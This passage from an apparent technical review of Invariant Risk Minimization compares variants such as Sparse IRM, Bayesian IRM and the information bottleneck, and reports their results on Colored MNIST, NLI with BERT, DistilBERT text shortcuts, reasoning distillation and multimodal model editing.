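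The number of connections alone probably does not explain this. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm keeps half of the weights, which leaves about 331,000 at width 640. An ordinary network of width 390 has about 305,000 and scored 47.3%, against 68.5% for the sparse one. The sparse network still has 16 weights per image, far too many for a simple counting argument to rule out memorisation. The cause may be which connections training selects, or the random switching itself, since individual images are harder to store in a network whose connections keep changing.

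Sparsity also did little without an invariance penalty. On 50,000 images of Colored MNIST, sparse ERM scored 23.5% at width 640 and ordinary ERM 22.6%. Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the colour from the features each method had learned. It was correct on 89% of test images with IRMv1's features and 83% with MRM's, but 50% with Sparse IRM's, which is chance.

In the 18-layer ResNet, Sparse IRM raised IRMv1's accuracy on Colored Object from 72.5% to 87.4%, close to the 87.9% reached by a model trained without the spurious backgrounds. On Cifar-MNIST, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 63.9%, still 20 points below a model trained without that dataset's spurious features. MRM scored 58.4% on Colored Object, 14 points below IRMv1 without pruning, which fits the objection that pruning after training can discard the invariant features.

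### Limiting the features in the last layer

Sparse IRM restricts the connections inside the network, but its last layer can still use every feature. Du and Banerjee restrict the last layer instead. They treat the network's final representation as a list of $d$ features, each invariant, spurious or random, and let the linear classifier $v$ use only $s$ of them. The earlier layers don't have to change, so the method can be applied to a pre-trained model.

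Trying every subset is not practical. If the representation has 512 features, as in a standard 18-layer ResNet, there are about $3 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose ten. Du and Banerjee use iterative hard thresholding, which repeats two steps:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the classifier's weights, using the training loss and the IRMv1 penalty.
2. Keep the $s$ largest weights, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.

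Their analysis uses the same kind of linear model as Zhou and colleagues' but lets each spurious feature have its own strength. It makes three main assumptions. The label is a fixed linear function of the invariant features plus noise, no noise term produces extreme values too often, and the amount of noise in a spurious feature differs between environments. If the subset can have at most $d_{\text{inv}}$ features, the invariant features then have a lower objective than any other subset with probability at least $1-\delta$, given

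$$n \ge O\!\left(\text{poly}(d_{\text{inv}})\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{E}|\,d}{\delta}\right)$$

examples per environment, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles $\log d$, so irrelevant features cost little extra data. Extra invariant features can cost much more, because the bound grows with a polynomial in their number.

This first guarantee assumes a search through all subsets. For iterative hard thresholding, Du and Banerjee prove a bound on the distance between the learned weights and the best invariant ones. One term of the bound shrinks as $\sqrt{d_{\text{inv}}\log d / n}$. Another term, $\sigma_{\text{inv}}/\kappa_s$, is constant, so the bound does not guarantee that the error will vanish with more data.

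The assumption that each feature is of one type matters for real networks. If a single unit responds to both green grass and the outline of a cow, the last layer can only keep or drop them together.

Du and Banerjee compared their method with IRMv1 and with their own run of Sparse IRM. Test accuracy is in per cent.

| Method | Cifar-MNIST, 18-layer ResNet | Full Colored MNIST, width 390 |
|---|---|---|
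| ERM | 44.9 | 28.3 |
| IRMv1 | 52.9 | 58.9 |
| Sparse IRM | 57.3 | 65.2 |
| IRMv1 with a sparse last layer | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| Model without the spurious feature | 77.9 | 71.4 |

The sparse last layer did best on the photographs, while Sparse IRM did slightly better on the digits. The sparse last layer added 4% to ERM's training time, compared with 23% for Sparse IRM.

These experiments are far from the theorem's setting, where a few invariant features are mixed with a great many others. The sparse methods removed only 12% of the weights, so a last layer with 512 inputs would keep about 450. This mild limit may also have weakened Sparse IRM. In Du and Banerjee's run, its training accuracy on Full Colored MNIST was 92.2%, compared with 78.4% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment at the same width, so it did not stop the network from memorising.

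### Averaging over classifiers

Lin and colleagues' Bayesian IRM keeps the full network and changes how the penalty measures invariance. IRMv1 computes the penalty from a single classifier, which may fit well by luck when there is little data. Bayesian IRM instead uses a posterior distribution over classifiers, which gives more probability to those that fit the data well and, through the prior, to those with small weights.

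Let $q$ be the distribution fitted to the pooled data and $q^e$ the one fitted to environment $e$ alone. The objective is

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_e \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\big] + \lambda \Big( \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{w^e \sim q^e}\big[\ln p(D^e \mid w^e, \Phi)\big] \Big),$$

where $\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to the correct labels in environment $e$. The first term rewards accuracy. The difference in brackets becomes more negative the better an environment's own classifiers fit its data compared with the shared ones. With a representation that uses only invariant features, the two distributions converge as the data grow, and the penalty disappears.

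Computing these distributions exactly would be too slow, so Lin and colleagues approximate each with a Gaussian that treats the classifier's weights as independent. They get the mean of each $q^e$ by taking one gradient step from the mean of $q$. They use the same random numbers to draw classifiers from both distributions, because the two averages are nearly equal close to an invariant solution and the sampling noise from independent draws would hide the difference. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the digit network and 1.1 times as long for the ResNet.

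The proof that every interpolating model solves IRM needs a single classifier with zero loss. Averaging over a Gaussian spread of classifiers blocks that step, because the average loss is above zero. But the method averages only over the last layer, so earlier layers could in principle still memorise each training label and pass it on. Every environment would then yield the same classifier.

Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest that this did not happen much. With 10,000 images of Colored MNIST, Bayesian IRM scored 67.4% at width 64 and 63.5% at width 1,024, a drop of about 4 points, compared with 23 for V-REx. At width 390, its training accuracy was 66.7% and its test accuracy 66.4%, as one would expect from a network that ignores colour. By the end of training, swapping the digits' colours changed almost none of its predictions. With only 5,000 images, it still scored 60.0%, compared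 with 26.2% for IRMv1.

Bayesian IRM also helped in the four-input regression, where the model is too small to memorise anything. When the number of examples fell from 5,000 to 500, its test error roughly doubled, from 1.82 to 3.86, while IRMv1's rose more than sixfold. So part of the method's benefit seems to come from a steadier estimate of the penalty.

Bayesian IRM's gains over IRMv1 were smaller with the 18-layer ResNet, from 71.4% to 78.1% on Colored Object and from 51.3% to 59.3% on Cifar-MNIST. Zhou and colleagues list the 78.1% beside 87.4% for their own method, Sparse IRM, but they used 5% label noise in Colored Object, while Lin and colleagues used 10%. It is fairer to compare each method with a model trained without the spurious backgrounds, which Bayesian IRM trailed by 7.2 points and Sparse IRM by 0.5.

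### Penalising the spread of the outputs

When labels contain no noise, an invariant rule and a rule that also uses the background can both have zero loss and zero penalty. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, address this case with an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little information about the input as the task allows. They measure information by entropy and use the variance of the model's output as a practical substitute, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance. The objective adds one term to IRMv1:

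$$\sum_e \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 + \gamma\, \text{Var}(\Phi) \right).$$

A small version of their main example shows the effect. Let the invariant feature $X_1$ equal the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and let the spurious feature $X_2$ agree with it 90% of the time. The classifier $aX_1 + bX_2$ makes no training errors whenever $a > |b|$, so the error rate cannot tell $b = 0$ from $b = 0.5$. But if $X_2$ can take the value $-4$ at test, the classifier with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$ outputs $-0.5$ for an example labelled $+1$. The variance of the output is

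$$a^2 + b^2 + 1.6\,ab.$$

Among classifiers whose smallest margin is 1, so that $a - |b| = 1$, any use of the spurious feature increases the variance. The variance is 1 at $b = 0$, 3.7 at $b = 0.5$ and 1.3 at $b = -0.5$.

Compression alone can also favour a shortcut. Suppose the label depends on whether two invariant bits differ, with some noise, and a single spurious bit predicts the label better in training. The invariant features take two bits to keep and the shortcut takes one, so the bottleneck favours the shortcut, and only the IRM penalty can exclude it. The simplicity argument therefore still applies when entropy is the measure of capacity.

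Ahuja and colleagues prove that the combined objective works in two linear settings. In classification, when the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label, ERM and IRM can fail, but adding the bottleneck to either one succeeds. The proof requires the training data to cover all values of the invariant features, and it sets the allowed training error equal to the label noise, which must therefore be known. In regression, when the spurious features carry extra information about the label, IRM succeeds and ERM fails, with or without the bottleneck. IRM's success requires more than $2d$ suitably varied environments.

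The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Colored MNIST, colour linked by selecting images | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| COCO objects | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |
| Camera-trap images | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |

The first two rows fit the theory. In the original task, the label noise lets colour carry information that shape lacks, and the IRM penalty accounts for most of the gain. In the second version, shape contains all the available information, and the bottleneck accounts for the whole gain. Combining the penalty and the bottleneck is less reliable in practice than in the theorem. On an artificial classification task without label noise, IRMv1 with the bottleneck had an error of 0% with three training environments but 43% with six. ERM with the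 bottleneck had an error of 2% with six.

### Extrapolating the penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* attributes the weakness of IRMv1 partly to environments that are too similar, a problem that a high-capacity model makes worse, and applies the extrapolation idea behind V-REx to the IRMv1 penalty. That penalty does not allow this directly, because it squares an average over the environment's data. The new method squares the slope for each example first and then averages:

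$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \ell(w \cdot \Phi(X^e), Y^e)\right|^2\right].$$

One version of the method penalises the largest weighted sum of these values, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. With two environments and a lowest allowed weight of $-1$, the penalty is twice the larger $J_e$ minus the smaller. The other version adds the variance of the $J_e$ to their sum.

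In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the penalty needs extrapolation to favour the invariant rule over the ERM rule, which follows colour. The invariant rule has $J_e = 0.19$ in both training environments, because even a correct rule has non-zero slopes on individual noisy examples. The ERM rule has $J_e = 0.10$ in one environment and 0.18 in the other, so a plain sum would favour it. With extrapolation and a lowest weight of $-1$, the penalty is 0.26 for the ERM rule and 0.19 for the invariant rule.

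The new penalty, like the original, falls to zero once a network fits its training data perfectly, so the method can help only before that point.

In a linear simulation with two fairly similar environments, the first version reduced IRMv1's error in the causal coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22. On Colored MNIST with an 18-layer ResNet, IRMv1 scored 64.7%, the first version 66.8% and the variance version 68.1%, but in a three-layer network the first version did better than the variance version. The paper suggests that the largest penalty keeps moving from one environment to another during training, causing abrupt shifts in the gradient that a large network tolerates less well.

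### Settings and results beyond artificial shortcuts

All these methods require an environment label for each example, and each adds a setting to choose. For the sparse methods, the ideal value depends on the number of invariant features, which nobody knows in advance. Zhou and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to $K$. Du and Banerjee chose $s$ by a grid search for each dataset, and small changes made little difference. Tuning on held-out data from the training environments could still select too loose a limit, just as it can select too small a penalty weight.

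The table compares the methods and gives their results on images to which nobody had added a shortcut.

| Method | What it restricts | What someone must set | Accuracy without an added shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay with IRMv1 | Size of the weights | Strength of the decay | No result |
| Sparse IRM | Number of connections | Limit $K$ | No result |
| Sparse last layer | Number of features used | Limit $s$ | No result |
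| Bayesian IRM | Reliance on one exact classifier | Prior | PACS 76.3%, VLCS 56.7% |
| Information bottleneck with IRMv1 | Variance of the output | Weight $\gamma$ | Camera traps 54.1% |
| Penalty extrapolation (variance version) | Differences in $J_e$ between environments | Weight on the variance | PACS 75.9%, VLCS 58.4% |

PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. ERM scored 76.7% on PACS and 57.7% on VLCS in the same experiments, while plain IRMv1 scored 75.5% and 58.4%. No variant beat ERM on PACS, and most of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. On the camera-trap images, the bottleneck raised ERM from 49.8% to 56.4% but did not improve IRMv1, so the best result on those images came from restricting capacity without an invariance penalty.

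The large gains all come from tasks in which researchers planted a strong shortcut and then reversed it. In PACS and VLCS, environments differ mainly in the style or source of the images rather than in a correlation with the label, so IRM may have little to correct, whatever the network's capacity.

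## Does IRM help pre-trained models and realistic tasks?

IRM showed no clear advantage over ERM in the best-known comparisons on realistic data. Its reported gains are larger in later experiments with pre-trained networks, but mostly on tasks where researchers had added a shortcut or strengthened an existing one. None of these experiments varies only network size, so they are better evidence about the IRM penalty than about capacity.

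### Benchmarks and model selection

DomainBed, a benchmark suite by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, produced an awkward result for IRM, which both had helped devise. Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), summarise the result by saying that ERM outperformed every other method when tuning and model selection were careful. Qiao and Low say more cautiously that no method clearly beat ERM. ERM and IRM nearly tied on the suite's version of Colored MNIST, which fits either description.

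The WILDS benchmark (Koh and colleagues, 2021) uses naturally occurring shifts, including new domains and changes in the mix of subgroups, and covers both language and images. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither IRM nor the other robustness methods tested on WILDS consistently outperformed ordinary training. The results on both benchmarks are for the networks in use at the time.

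These results depend partly on how researchers choose a method's settings. Choosing them using only held-out data from the training environments tends to favour a weak penalty, and can rule out IRM altogether. In nine text-classification settings, Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ERM on data like the training data, and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the shortcut reversed. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy on held-out training data would have picked ERM in all nine.

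So when a benchmark that uses this rule finds no benefit from IRM, IRM may not help on those tasks, or the rule may have rejected the settings in which it works. Holding out a whole training environment would be a better way to choose settings, but it requires at least three environments. With only two, IRM would have to train on a single environment, and its penalty cannot detect a spurious correlation from one environment alone.

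Grunenwald and colleagues instead chose their penalty weight by OOD accuracy. They settled on 100 because it was best or nearly best in 31 of 48 conditions. Their gains therefore show roughly what IRM can do for someone who already knows how the test data will differ from the training data.

Qiao and Low later compared the methods on real images, using pre-trained networks and adding label noise. According to their theory, IRM and V-REx have an advantage under label noise because both resist fitting wrong labels during training, and in synthetic experiments this did reduce reliance on the shortcut. On real data, they found no clear evidence that these methods outperformed ERM. They suspect that ERM's failure on spurious correlations is less severe in practice than in theory. Pre-training may be one reason, but their experiments cannot separate its effect from that of scale.

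### Language inference with BERT

Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task from Sanh and colleagues' experiment, in three steps of increasing realism. They tuned their models without OOD data.

The first step was a toy task in which each sentence was one character long, and the first sentence implied the second if their characters matched. 25% of the labels were flipped, and an added character agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. At test, the added character never agreed with the label. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% at test, while IRM scored 75.4% in training and 100% at test, as the theory predicts. The network had only ten hidden units and 20,000 training examples, so it had little capacity to memorise.

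In the second step they fine-tuned BERT-base on SNLI, a set of about 549,000 real sentence pairs. They put an artificial token in front of the second sentence of each pair. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three levels of agreement between token and label.

| Model | Token right 80% of the time | Token right 33% | Token never right |
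|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without tokens | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

When the token was always wrong, ERM trailed the model trained without tokens by 9.8 points, and IRM closed 4.3 points of that gap. ERM had less accuracy to lose here than on Colored MNIST because the invariant features are the better predictor even in training. The sentences themselves predict the label about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the token.

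For the last step Dranker and colleagues used shortcuts that were already in the data. These were the hypothesis bias, meaning clues such as negations in the second sentence alone, and the overlap bias, meaning shared words. Nobody can set the strength of such a bias directly, so they built the environments indirectly:

1. Train a deliberately limited model that receives only the biased information, such as the second sentence.
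2. Call an example unbiased if this model is close to undecided, aligned if it is confidently right, and misaligned if it is confidently wrong.
3. Draw examples so that 70% of the biased ones are aligned in the first environment and 90% in the second.

Bias strength is the share of aligned examples among the biased ones, and bias prevalence is the share of biased examples in the whole environment. An environment with 700 aligned, 300 misaligned and 220 unbiased examples has a strength of 70% and a prevalence of 82%. The table gives accuracy for the hypothesis bias and the macro F1 score for the overlap bias. Macro F1 is an average over classes of a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

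| Bias and method | Unbiased | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, ERM | 84.5 | 97.4 | 62.6 |
| Hypothesis, IRM | 82.6 | 91.4 | 65.1 |
| Overlap, ERM | 85.2 | 96.7 | 62.7 |
| Overlap, IRM | 83.8 | 95.4 | 64.1 |

IRM gained 2.5 points on misaligned examples for the hypothesis bias and 1.5 for the other bias. Across five runs, the first gain is about twice its standard error and the second is smaller than its standard error. For the hypothesis bias, IRM also lost 6.0 points on aligned examples, so it would be more accurate on a test set of biased examples only if more than about 70% of them were misaligned. The labels may explain part of the remaining difficulty, because human annotators also disagreed more often about the misaligned examples.

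The models' robustness also did not transfer to related tests. IRM did worse than ERM on HANS, the set of pairs with high word overlap, and about as well as ERM on a set of pairs with rewritten first sentences. Dranker and colleagues suspect that the biases in these tests differ from those they built their environments around.

Grunenwald and colleagues cite this work as also finding limited benefits when MNLI's natural genres served as environments, but its published experiments do not include that comparison. The environments in those experiments all vary a known bias, so the results cannot show how IRM performs when the only available split is one that came with the data.

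### Prevalence, strength and amount of data

Dranker and colleagues then varied three properties of the training data one at a time. IRM did better as the bias became more prevalent. One possible reason is that the penalty squares an average slope over all the examples in an environment. If the unbiased examples contribute no slope, the penalty for a given model is proportional to the square of the prevalence. Compared with its value if every example were biased, the penalty would be about two-thirds as large at the hypothesis bias's 82% prevalence and about a quarter as large at the overlap bias's 52%.

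In the natural tasks, both methods got worse on misaligned examples as the bias grew stronger, but ERM got worse faster, so IRM's advantage grew.

With the natural biases, ERM did better than IRM when training data were scarce. For the overlap bias, IRM beat ERM only at the largest training set size tested, about 150,000 examples. With the artificial token, IRM did at least as well as ERM at every size, though less reliably at the small ones, and its advantage seemed to shrink as the training set grew.

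Some of the failed IRM runs on small datasets were close to chance even on the training data, because they had collapsed to a nearly constant prediction. Overfitting does not explain these runs, even though BERT-base has thousands of parameters for each of 25,000 training examples. A network that had memorised its data would have high training accuracy. Dranker and colleagues leave open how to adjust the penalty weight during training to prevent such a collapse.

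ERM and IRM fine-tuned the same network, so model size cannot explain a difference between their results. The comparison does not test whether a larger or smaller BERT would have gained more from the IRM penalty.

### Three ways to create a shortcut in text

Grunenwald and colleagues kept capacity low on purpose. They used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, and froze all of them. The network turns each text into 768 numbers, and a single linear layer turns those numbers into a prediction. They trained only this layer, using either ERM or IRM, so any difference in results comes from the objective.

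Their main question was whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They compared three mechanisms:

- **Label-generated.** The label causes the shortcut, as in Colored MNIST. A word such as "moon" or "sun" appears before every common function word and matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, after the researchers have flipped 20% of the labels.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreports this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
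- **Selection bias.** The text stays as it was, but the researchers keep examples selectively, so that an existing feature agrees with the label in 70% or 90% of them. For book reviews the feature is the star rating, and for the other two datasets it is the length of the text.

The datasets were Amazon book reviews that readers had found helpful or unhelpful, AG News articles on four topics, and IMDB plot descriptions of thrillers and romances. Each had between 70,000 and just over 100,000 training examples. The researchers reversed the shortcut at test time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, and how many percentage points of accuracy IRM lost on data like the training data.

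| Mechanism | Dataset | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed | Gain | Loss in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 11.7 | 67.2 | 55.5 | 5.6 |
| Label-generated | AG News | 41.7 | 79.8 | 38.1 | 4.1 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 14.7 | 72.8 | 58.1 | 2.2 |
| Confounding | Amazon | 50.1 | 63.8 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Confounding | AG News | 24.4 | 69.9 | 45.5 | 11.7 |
| Confounding | IMDB | 62.2 | 69.1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
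| Selection bias | Amazon | 54.4 | 72.1 | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| Selection bias | AG News | 75.6 | 83.6 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Selection bias | IMDB | 20.9 | 70.1 | 49.2 | 7.8 |

IRM outperformed ERM in all nine settings, and its scores span a much narrower range than ERM's, so the size of the gain depends mostly on how poorly ERM performed. Without a model trained on shortcut-free text as a baseline, it is impossible to tell how much further IRM could have improved.

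The gains under confounding are the least secure. In Grunenwald and colleagues' search over penalty weights, ERM had higher OOD accuracy than IRM under confounding on every dataset, at every noise level and with every weight tried, although they describe IRM as consistently better. On AG News with 20% label noise, ERM scored 81.4% in the search but 24.4% in the main results. The search scores are averages over two strengths of the correlation, but an average of two accuracies cannot reach 81.4% if one of them is 24.4%, so the two experiments must have used different conditions. The selection-bias results may also not be directly comparable between datasets. Those for Amazon and AG News are close to the search scores without label noise, while the IMDB result is close to the one with 20% noise.

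### Label noise and class proportions

The search also shows how much the gains depend on label noise. The next table gives OOD accuracy (%) for the label-generated shortcut, with a penalty weight of 100.

| Dataset | ERM, no noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRM, no noise | IRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| AG News | 80.7 | 30.9 | 73.3 | 80.5 |
| IMDB | 51.6 | 7.5 | 68.5 | 73.8 |

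Label noise severely hurt ERM but hardly affected IRM, or even helped it. With clean labels on AG News, ERM beat IRM by 7.4 points. Raising the penalty weight from 75 to 125 in that setting also lowered IRM's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.7%. This resembles Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example, in which a heavy IRMv1 penalty increases reliance on the shortcut when the invariant feature is the stronger predictor. In AG News, the article's own words probably also predict its topic better than the inserted word does.

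All of these experiments kept the classes equally common in every environment. When class frequencies differ between environments, IRM can reject good evidence if the label causes the text, as a film's genre shapes its plot description. For example, a phrase might be three times as common in descriptions of thrillers as in those of romances. If half the films are thrillers and the rest are romances, a description containing the phrase has a 75% chance of describing a thriller. If only a fifth are thrillers, the chance is 43%. The relation between genre and wording is the same in both cases, but the best prediction differs, so IRM would treat the phrase as unstable.

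Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the shortcut differed between the two training environments. IRM began to outperform ERM at small differences and tended to keep improving as the difference grew, much as Choe and colleagues had found on Colored MNIST.

### What a single trained layer implies

The linear layer has 768 weights for the two-class tasks and four times as many for AG News. A linear classifier can generally fit random labels on up to about twice as many examples as it has weights, so the limit for the two-class tasks is roughly 1,500 examples. The Amazon training set has 80,000, so the layer cannot memorise the exceptions to a shortcut or bring the penalty to zero by fitting every label.

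The overfitting account therefore predicts that the IRM penalty should keep working in these experiments, and it did. But the experiments do not test that account, because they include no model with more trainable capacity. One could test it by unfreezing more and more of DistilBERT's layers on the same data. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that a fully fine-tuned model might satisfy the penalty without generalising better. Their results suggest that a practical option is to freeze all but the last layer of a large pre-trained network and apply IRM only to that layer, as the sparse method of Du and Banerjee also allows.

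### Biographies and actor names

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested more natural shortcuts using Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They paired a profession held mostly by men with one held mostly by women, such as physician and nurse, and trained the same linear layer to tell them apart. Gender was not an input to the model, but names and pronouns in the biographies indicated it.

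Average OOD accuracy across ten pairs of professions rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five with the least similar (from 58.4% to 85.3%). Gender was a more useful cue for ERM when the professions were hard to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy by 38.8 points, but only to 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

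The association between gender and profession is real, but the researchers strengthened it by resampling the data so that 99% of the people in one environment and 80% in the other had the gender typical of their profession. They tested only on people whose gender was atypical of their profession. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because otherwise the vocabulary of each profession would have predicted the label too well for gender to matter. In a supplementary test with six professions and a single run, ERM scored 70.6% even with the association reversed, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed gender. Ordinary training can therefore largely ignore a spurious correlation in a realistic task.

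Capacity was less clearly limited here than in the main experiments. The smallest training sets may have had only about 2,000 examples, not many more than the roughly 1,500 that the layer could fit with random labels.

The second test used ActorCorr, a set of film reviews in which 5% have had an actor's name replaced. In those reviews, Morgan Freeman's name goes with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. Each test review appears in three versions, with no added name, with the name that fits its label, and with the misleading name. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

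| Method | All test reviews | No added name | Fitting name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 |
| IRM, weight 100 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 |

With a weight of 10, IRM scored 74.5% on all test reviews, a gain of 0.6 points, which is no larger than the spread between runs. With a weight of 100, it was 3.5 points worse than ERM overall but 9.7 points better when the name was misleading. Both comparisons measure OOD accuracy in some sense, but the overall score includes reviews in which the shortcut helps, so using the shortcut can raise that score.

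The names still affected the model's accuracy under the strong penalty, with a weight of 100. Adding Adam Sandler's name to a positive review made the model about 5 points more accurate, while adding Morgan Freeman's to a negative review made it about 15 points less accurate. These effects partly cancel in the average. The names may already have had different associations in DistilBERT before training, which one penalty weight for both classes could not correct.

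The best weight also depended on how common the names were. When 25% of reviews contained one, a weight of 50 raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and cut the average harm from a misleading name by about 60%. Dranker and colleagues had also found that IRM did better when biases were more common.

### Distilling reasoning into a smaller language model

Work on larger language models has used invariance penalties mainly as baselines or as one part of a new method. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on step-by-step solutions written by GPT-4.5. They froze the original weights and trained small added matrices with a total of about 83 million parameters. The environments were mathematics, medicine, law and science, and GPT-4.5 had rewritten each problem for all four while keeping its logical structure.

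IRM beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.4 to 4.0 points in OOD accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, and V-REx by 2.8 to 4.7. However, IRM also improved accuracy on data like the training data, by 1.5 to 2.1 points. A penalty that removes a useful shortcut should lower that accuracy, as it did in all nine of Grunenwald and colleagues' settings. Some of the OOD gain may therefore come from something other than removing shortcuts.

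Cheng and colleagues' tests of their own method point to the training data. Their method compares the gradients for the four versions of a problem, one parameter at a time. If $V$ is the variance of a parameter's gradient across the domains, they multiply its average gradient by

$$e^{-\tau V},$$

with $\tau = 0.5$. A parameter on which the domains agree gets its full update, and one on which they disagree strongly gets almost none. The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent on the three benchmarks for which they report these comparisons.

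| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| Problems from one domain only | 65.8 | 61.9 | 70.9 |
| Four domains, plain average of gradients | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Four domains, with the variance rule | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

Moving from one domain to four added about 8 points on average, and the variance rule added about 4 more. Averaging the gradients over the four domains, which is close to ERM on varied data, beat IRM by about 6 points on every benchmark. IRM's penalty hurt performance if IRM trained on the same four-domain problems, but if it trained on less varied problems, the data explain more of the differences in the table than the penalty does.

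ARB accuracy rose from 79.4% to 89.2% when different versions of the same problem could appear in both the training and test sets, because the model could recognise the structure of problems it had already seen.

Every trained model in this comparison had seven billion parameters, so the gains do not come from a change of scale, but the comparison also cannot show how they depend on scale. GPT-4.5 scored 88.7% on the same OOD test, 2.5 points below its in-distribution score, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning dropped 10.2 points. This only weakly suggests that scale can narrow the gap without any penalty term, because the two models also differ in training, and GPT-4.5 wrote the solutions that the smaller one learned from.

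### Editing multimodal models

Knowledge editing changes a fact or skill in a trained model without retraining all of it. A good edit should also apply when someone rephrases the question (generality) and should leave unrelated answers alone (locality). *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats editing models that take images and text as an OOD problem, in which different ways of prompting for the edited fact act as environments.

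Their method, ODEdit, builds on Lai and Wang's account of IRM as total variation. IRMv1 squares the slope of the loss with respect to the classifier, whereas ODEdit averages the size of that slope over classifiers and then squares the average. A small extra network sets the penalty weight during training. It is trained to maximise the penalty, while the edited model is trained to reduce it. This adaptive weight did better than fixed weights, which were either too weak to help or so strong that they lowered three of the measures.

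ODEdit can be added to existing editing methods. The table shows generality, in per cent, on a visual question-answering task for BLIP2-OPT (2.7 billion parameters) and MiniGPT-4 (7 billion).

| Editing method | BLIP2-OPT | BLIP2-OPT with ODEdit | MiniGPT-4 | MiniGPT-4 with ODEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100 | 97.5 |
| MEND | 97.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| T-Patcher | 77.8 | 80.5 | 68.8 | 72.1 |
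| UniKE | 87.2 | 89.3 | 81.3 | 83.2 |

The gains are small and show no consistent relation to model size. Even a consistent relation would not settle whether size affects the gains, because the two models also have different architectures.

It is also doubtful that the invariance penalty produced the gains in generality. ODEdit includes a separate loss that pulls the model's internal representations of the original and rephrased prompts together. When Su and colleagues removed that loss and kept the penalty, generality for UniKE on BLIP2-OPT fell from 89.3% to 86.6%, below the 87.2% of UniKE alone. On an image-captioning task it fell to 71.2%, compared with 73.8% for UniKE alone. The share of edits that succeeded on the original question stayed at about 96.5% without that loss, two points above UniKE alone, so the penalty may have contributed to this gain instead.
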